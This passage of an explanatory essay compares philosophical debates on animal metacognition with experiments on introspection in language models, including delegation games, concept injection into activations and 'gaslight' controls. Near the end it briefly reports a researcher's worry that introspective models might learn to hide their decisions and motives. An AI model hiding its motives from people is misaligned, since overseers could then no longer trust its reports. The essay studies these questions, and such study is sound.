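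Nicholson and colleagues suggest that easy processing produces a good feeling, which makes a risky bet look attractive, and that difficult processing does the opposite. This could explain the illusions, because a cue that made processing easier without improving the answer would produce overconfident bets. The prefrontal results might likewise reflect damage to risk appraisal, which uses memory but is a separate process.

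But this explanation is now close to Proust's, because it too makes the monkey's decision depend on a feeling caused by how smoothly its cognition is running. The remaining disagreement is over whether that makes the feeling metacognitive.

### Whether Carruthers wins by definition

Proust complains that defining metacognition as second-order means "making theory a matter of definition". She prefers Nelson and Narens's looser definition, which requires only monitoring and control. Carruthers replies that even metacognition without concepts must represent something mental.

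Proust denies that these feelings represent the animal's own mental states, and Langland-Hassan thinks this leaves a gap in her position. A feeling of difficulty might instead represent the task as hard. Perner compared the judgment that a task is hard to "This room is hot", which depends on the speaker's sensations but isn't about them.

Carruthers also worries that if responding to one's own ignorance counts as metacognition, the term becomes trivial. Proust answers that automatic processes, such as those that adjust a movement, do not count, because procedural metacognition produces conscious feelings that the whole animal can use or ignore in deciding what to do.

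Proust is right that Carruthers cannot settle by definition how psychologists should use the word "metacognition". But his requirement is not arbitrary, because many of the experimenters wanted to show that animals are aware of their own uncertainty, and a feeling that a task is hard would not show that. Proust's answer to the charge of triviality also depends on animals having conscious feelings. She infers these feelings from similarities in behaviour and brain anatomy, but they are harder to establish than the monitoring itself.

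Langland-Hassan suggests a compromise, in which a person may reach the thought "I don't know" by first finding a question hard. The animals' first-order sense of difficulty would then be a component of human self-knowledge, even if the animals never went on to form that thought. This makes the experiments relevant to metacognition without treating them as tests of it. But if people did get from difficulty to confidence in this way, those who were good at deciding when to opt out should also have been good at judging their confidence, and Nicholson and colleagues found little sign of that.

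### Reward prediction errors

In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Shea argued that some simple brain signals represent other representations. If he is right, metacognition can meet Carruthers's requirement without concepts.

Shea's example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an animal stores an estimate *V* of the reward an action will bring. When it receives a reward *r*, its brain computes a prediction error, δ, and uses it to update the estimate:

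δ = *r* − *V*

new *V* = old *V* + αδ

The learning rate α determines how far one result shifts the estimate. If an animal expects 0.6 and receives 1, the error δ is 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the new estimate is 0.8. Researchers have recorded signals in animals' brains that behave like δ.

Shea holds that what a signal represents depends on what it does. The error signal corrects the stored estimate by an amount that depends on how far off the estimate was. He argues that the signal therefore represents the estimate as too low or too high, and that it is a metarepresentation because the estimate is itself a representation.

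One can also read the signal as first-order. The stored estimate is roughly a running average of past rewards, so the signal may represent only that this reward was larger than the action usually brings. That would explain the correction just as well, because raising the estimate after an unusually large reward tends to make it more accurate. Langland-Hassan worries more broadly that if representing one's own states without concepts is enough for metacognition, then swatting a fly might count, since the brain constantly predicts movements and corrects its predictions.

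Carruthers also criticised Shea's proposal. He concluded that the most plausible cases of explicit metacognition without concepts are appraisals of the value of mental effort. "Explicit" here means that a signal in the brain represents the mental state, whether or not the animal is conscious of it.

### Signals of ignorance and effort

In 2022 Carruthers and Williams divided metacognition into two kinds. Model-based metacognition uses at least a simple model of one's own mind, while model-free metacognition represents a state or process in oneself without one. They argued that the behavioural tests used with animals provide no evidence of even a simplified form of model-based metacognition, because performance on those tests seems to share no resources with human judgments of confidence. They considered four candidates for model-free metacognition, rejecting two and accepting two.

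One candidate they accepted is a signal with the content "unknown", which they think is involved in curiosity, interest and failed searches of memory. Carruthers had argued for a signal of ignorance in 2021, as *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* explains. In many models of recognition, evidence for each possible answer builds up separately, and the first answer to reach a threshold wins. A chimpanzee watching two males threaten each other might accumulate evidence for each of them winning. If curiosity began only when neither answer reached its threshold, the brain would have to wait for some time limit before giving up, but curiosity often starts almost at once.

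Carruthers therefore proposed that a separate signal builds up when recognition is failing and competes with the possible answers. If it reaches its threshold first, the animal becomes curious. He based this partly on a successful model of how people decide whether a string of letters is a word, in which a "not a word" signal competes with the signals for known words. He accepts that the signal he proposed represents ignorance, because its function is to carry information about ignorance.

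The comparison supports the mechanism better than it supports this description of the mechanism's content. "Not a word" describes a string of letters, and the signal behind curiosity might similarly describe an object as unfamiliar. Carruthers had spent years asking whether content about the world was enough to explain apparent metacognition in animals, and the same question applies to his own proposal.

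The other candidate is a graded signal of mental effort, which represents how heavily the animal is currently using its executive resources, such as directed attention. Many animals decide how much attention to give a task, and Carruthers and Williams argue that they do so by appraising this signal. This signal is harder to explain as a representation of the world, because the same task can demand less effort after practice and more when the animal is tired, although nothing about the task has changed.

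These proposals revise Carruthers's 2008 view, which explained the animals' behaviour without any metarepresentation. As late as 2019, he and Williams wrote that questioning attitudes respond to ignorance "but without representing ignorance". He now accepts that a searching monkey probably does represent its ignorance, in a minimal way. This may also apply to Hampton's memory test. If a failed memory search produces a signal meaning "unknown", a monkey that looks for a memory of the picture and finds none may represent that it lacks one. That would still leave open whether the signal leads the monkey to decline the test.

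Carruthers keeps his explanation of why animals opt out on perceptual tasks. He still denies that the experiments show animals applying concepts of mental states to themselves or using a model of their own minds. He also keeps his mindreading theory of self-knowledge, but only as a theory of model-based metacognition, so an ignorance signal in a species without mindreading would not count against it.

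The revision has also partly reversed his disagreement with Proust. In 2019 she asked whether a curious animal merely detects its ignorance or compares its uncertainty with a threshold, and Carruthers's later account includes a graded signal with a threshold. He now goes further than she does in one respect, because he thinks the animal represents its ignorance, while she denies that procedural metacognition represents any mental states.

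### Curiosity without questions

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* removes the questions from Carruthers's account but keeps the ignorance signal, for several reasons. Even a simple question such as "where the food is" requires something like a general concept of place, which bees may lack. A young rat's urge to explore a maze fades gradually as it learns the layout, whereas a simple question seems to be either answered or not. Animals also weigh curiosity against fear and hunger, and it is unclear how they could if the question itself did not seem good or bad to them.

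In the new theory, an ignorance signal directly triggers urges to look, approach or sniff. The brain predicts the results of these actions and assigns them a value, which the animal can weigh against the danger of going closer. Learning is rewarding and weakens the signal, so the urge fades.

Goupil and Proust argued in 2023 that curiosity is a metacognitive feeling caused by signals that one needs information. The manuscript's account includes such signals but does not need the feeling, except perhaps to explain what people say about their curiosity. The manuscript also expresses doubt that metacognitive feelings are as widespread among animals as curiosity is.

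The theory could apply even to insects, which brings back the worry about triviality. If an exploring bee has a signal that represents its ignorance, then nearly all animals may have metacognition in this minimal sense. Carruthers calls this kind innocent, because the signal does a single job and contributes nothing to self-awareness. But the more animals have it, the less it helps to explain what experimenters thought was special about macaques and apes.

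*Submetacognition*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, goes further in doing without metarepresentation. It proposes that animals and people rarely, if ever, need to represent their own mental states to guide their actions flexibly, because access to their own behaviour is enough. Hampton's memory test is a difficult case for this proposal, since the monkeys had to accept or decline the test before they saw its pictures, and so could not use their own hesitation over the answers as a cue.

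## What the argument implies for tests of self-knowledge in AI systems

Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike animals, these models can describe their own minds in words. But they learned to write from text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, so a convincing description may be only imitation. Some researchers have therefore borrowed methods from comparative psychology, and others have objected to the results much as Carruthers objected to the animal experiments. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), for example, raise such an objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They cite Carruthers, but the application to AI is their own.

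### Delegating a question

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out response into a Delegate Game. A model first reads a record of how often its teammate was right in an earlier round. It then answers each hard question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong. He used 447 science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version, and tested 17 models from six companies. The newest dated from August 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

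A model could delegate sensibly just by detecting that a question would be hard for anyone. To account for this, Ackerman controlled for the question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human-rated difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together after removing what the controls explain.

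Many models delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, but the highest partial correlation was 0.3, which means that correctness explained about 9% of the remaining variation. Correctness is a rough measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's original answer:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

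Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to answer *i*. A model that gives one answer 0.97 and three others 0.01 each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, and one that gives all four 0.25 has an entropy of 2 bits. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models generally scored higher on both measures.

Even so, most models played badly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Superficial cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and the models sometimes used these cues badly. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those.

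Carruthers's first-order explanation of opting out fits this game well. Suppose a model's favourite answer has a probability of 0.4 and its teammate is right 60% of the time. Answering gives the team a 40% chance of a point and delegating gives it a 60% chance, so the model should delegate. If the favourite answer had a probability of 0.9, the model should answer. This calculation is only about the answer and the teammate. Entropy measures how a model's belief is spread over the possible answers, so a first-order explanation also predicts the correlation with entropy. Ackerman's controls count against the idea that models decide only by how hard a question looks, but not against the first-order explanation.

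Ackerman considers a related possibility, that the candidate answers compete with "delegate" to be the model's next output. He found that models could still succeed when they only had to output "answer" or "delegate". This version resembles Hampton's memory test, in which monkeys had to accept or decline the test before they saw the pictures. Ackerman's result makes direct competition a less likely explanation, but a model can still form a strong or weak belief about the answer before it chooses.

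### Changing an answer it cannot see

In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question from the earlier test, reads that its previous answer was wrong and has to choose a different one. It does not see the previous answer, and the message is not always true. In a neutral version, the message is that the answer was lost in transmission. Ackerman compared the share of answers that changed in the game, *c*, with the share that changed in the neutral version, *c*₀:

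score = (*c* − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀)

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game would score 0.375, and one that changed every answer in the game would score 1. According to Ackerman, even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

He checked whether the successful models were choosing at random, picking implausible answers or adding noise to their choices. None of these explained the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either set of multiple-choice questions. When these models changed an answer, they tended to switch to the one they had originally ranked second.

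This game is harder to explain with first-order states. A model can't work out which answer to avoid just from being unsure about the question, so it has to connect the message about its previous answer with the answer it now favours. But it could do that by treating the message as a clue that the question's most tempting answer is wrong. A person who heard that a stranger had got the question wrong could reason the same way and choose the second most tempting answer. Ackerman tested three alternative explanations, but not this one. A researcher could test it by telling the model that somebody else's answer was wrong and checking whether the model switches just as often.

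A model might also work out its answer again, assume that it answered the same way before, and avoid that answer. Singh and colleagues discuss this kind of self-simulation in connection with a 2024 experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted features of their own responses. They argue that self-simulation requires no second-order computation, because the model can produce a response internally and then identify the feature. In the Second Chance Game, the model would need to assume only one thing about itself, that its answer has not changed.

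Ackerman also found that models were more likely to change an answer if they had initially been less certain of it. A model that predicted its answer and then avoided it should do so most easily when the prediction was clear. It looks more as if the message changed weak preferences more easily than strong ones.

### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), who works at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, altered models' internal states and then asked the models about them, so that their answers could be checked against a known change. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference served as a pattern for the concept of dust. In a later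 conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, sometimes added such a pattern, and asked whether the model detected anything.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, the publicly available versions of Claude never reported one. A success counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from reading its own mention of the concept.

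The patterns did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which counts against the explanation that they just made "yes" more likely. They might also have made the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect an injection would give it an opportunity. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

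Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, identify a problem that this experiment avoids. When researchers train a model to behave in some way and it then describes itself accurately, the training may have produced the behaviour and the description separately, so that the description doesn't depend on the state it describes. They knew of no other experiment that effectively ruled this out.

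Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. A model's description of its state must be accurate, must depend causally on that state, and must not come from reading its own output. The description must also derive from a representation of the state as a mental state, such as "a thought about love" rather than an urge to say "love". This last requirement is close to Carruthers's, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not show directly that it is met. The indirect argument is that an urge to say "dust" would not by itself produce an answer to a yes-or-no question about injected thoughts, so the model must have registered that it had an unexpected thought. But it might have registered only that something was out of place.

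### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for showing that a model monitors its own states. One is privileged access, which means that the test must depend on facts about the model's internal states that cannot be recovered from its input alone. They express this with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an input *t*, the activations *h*(*t*) that it produces and the correct answer *y*(*t*):

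I(*t*; *y*(*t*)) must be low, and I(*h*(*t*); *y*(*t*)) must be high

Read literally, this condition rules out any test whose correct answer depends only on the activations of an unaltered model. Those activations follow entirely from the input, so anyone who repeated the model's calculations could recover the answer. The condition makes more sense if it excludes only simpler ways to recover the answer. Lindsey's experiments meet even the literal condition, because the researcher changes the activations without changing the input.

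The other condition is second-order computation, in which the model represents one of its own states or processes. Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with sentiment analysis. A model uses its activations to classify a review as positive, as it does in every task, but nobody concludes that it is monitoring them. Hampton's results raised the same issue, since a private memory can still be first-order.

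A 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues goes far towards meeting the first condition but does not meet the second. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained two models to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to features of products such as condos and refrigerators. The models saw example choices but never the weights. When asked for the weights, they gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices, while untrained models' answers were unrelated to those weights. No one could have guessed the weights from the question alone, but the models might have retrieved a stored fact about their preferences instead of monitoring how they chose.

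### Tests that a simpler system can pass

Singh and colleagues argue that some experiments fail even the first condition. In one 2025 experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label more. The model might have succeeded by understanding the sentences, since the groups could reflect whether the conduct was wrong. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on a pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

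But that failure may not reveal much about introspection, because an arbitrary pattern of activations has no obvious counterpart among the states that people can report. No one would expect a person to report the average activity of randomly chosen neurons.

In another experiment, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts containing a false claim that conflicted with a fact the model had learned. They measured how strongly each belief showed up in the model's activations, divided the results into three bands and had the model predict the band. Singh and colleagues compared the models with simple classifiers that received only the initial encodings of two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome". For the learned fact, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and the best classifier 50%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. This is good evidence that the task does not require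 privileged access, but the models did not do very well at it, since always choosing the most common band would have been right 42% of the time.

Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition to Lindsey's experiment. They left the activations unchanged and put a sentence such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. A model that specifically detects changes to its activations should not report an injection here, but one that detects anything odd may well do so. The table gives the percentage of trials on which a model reported an injection, for one of the two wordings they used with each set of options.

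| Model and options | No manipulation | Altered activations | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: injection or nothing | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B: injection or nothing | 0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B: injection, altered prompt or nothing | 11.7 | 40.2 | 17.3 |

Gemma reported an injection far more often when the prompt was odd than when an injection had occurred. It had no option to report an altered prompt, so "injection" may have been the nearest available answer. Llama 3.1 70B had that option, but on trials with altered activations it chose "altered prompt" almost as often as "injection" (37.6% against 40.2%).

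Singh and colleagues conclude that the models cannot reliably tell the two manipulations apart, but the figures for Llama 3.1 70B are consistent with a weak ability to do so. Among trials where it reported a manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time when the activations had been changed and 38% when the prompt had. Results also varied widely between concepts. On 55% of trials with an altered prompt, it reported no manipulation, although the odd sentence was in the prompt. These failures may reflect trouble with the task itself, not just with introspection.

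They also could not test the Claude models Lindsey had used. Lindsey found that Claude could copy a sentence correctly while naming an unrelated concept injected at the same point, so it did not simply mistake the injected concept for text. But in that experiment the question specified whether to report the text or the model's "thoughts", whereas in the gaslight test the model had to identify the source of the oddity itself.

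### What an anomaly detector represents

Lindsey suggests the injection results may come from a mechanism that detects activations that don't fit the context. Singh and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Uzay Macar, Lindsey and others found an anomaly-detecting circuit in Gemma 3 27B, but argue that the circuit could be first-order or second-order.

The signal's function may help to decide whether it represents the text or the model's own processing. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injected concepts during training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. On a view like Shea's, a signal's function determines its content. If the mechanism developed to notice text that does not fit, then on that view the signal probably represents the text as odd. If it developed to notice when the model's own processing has gone wrong, the signal could be metacognitive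 without using any concept of a mental state. The same question applies to the signal of ignorance that Carruthers proposes in curious animals.

Singh and colleagues list evidence that would help, though they do not offer a decisive test. A signal that represents abnormal processing should respond to several kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it to express doubt or change its approach. Researchers should also be able to distinguish the signal from simpler cues. For example, if injections happen to make activations unusually large, researchers could test the model with injections that do not have this effect, and with large activations that occur without an injection.

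### Whether a lighter definition is enough

Some researchers define introspection without requiring privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* describes and rejects another lightweight account, which requires a system to represent its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. *Introspection in LLMs* assumes that introspection means the same thing in people, animals and AI, even if it works differently in each. This would let researchers apply work on animals to AI, but the disputes about that work would apply to AI too.

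In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues reply that a definition like Comșa and Shanahan's is too broad. They asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If a model infers a high temperature from its own erratic prose, its report is accurate and partly caused by the temperature, but any other reader could have made the same inference. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to involve a process that gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They add that one might also exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron.

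This deals well with the temperature example, but it does not answer Carruthers's objection. A model that delegates when its belief in an answer is weak may reveal that weakness more reliably than an outsider could estimate it with the same amount of computation. It could therefore have the advantage Song and colleagues require with only a first-order belief.

How much the difference matters depends on what the test is for. If the goal is a model that declines questions it would get wrong, first-order beliefs will do, provided they are accurate enough. Lindsey hopes introspective models could also explain their decisions and motives, but worries that they might learn to hide them. A first-order belief, such as a weak belief about chemistry, would not help a model do either.

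### Self-knowledge without privileged access

Carruthers's theory of human self-knowledge raises a different doubt about these tests. If people learn what they think largely by interpreting themselves as they interpret others, a language model might also be able to apply a model of minds to its own words and conclude that it believes or wants something. That would be metacognition, because the language model would represent its own mental states, but it would not require privileged access. Carruthers's theory is about people, so extending it to language models is an inference. Singh and colleagues mention the theory but set this kind of self-knowledge aside, because it is relatively easy to achieve and recent claims about AI introspection concern something else.

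Lindsey's requirements exclude it too. In one trial that Lindsey counted as a failure, Claude denied detecting anything. It then began to describe its mental state, wrote the injected word "amphitheaters" and remarked that this was odd. Claude discovered something about its state by noticing what it had just written. On Carruthers's theory, people often discover what they think in much this way, through their own speech or inner speech.

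In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the matching concept into Claude's activations from before the word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect, so the answer depended partly on Claude's earlier activations. The invented reason, though, looks more like self-interpretation based on misleading evidence.

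A test for this kind of self-knowledge would need to show that a model represents its beliefs as beliefs. The model could do this by using a false belief it once held to explain something it did. It wouldn't have to understand itself better than an outsider could. Sentences containing "I believe" would not be enough, since a model can learn to produce them from human text.
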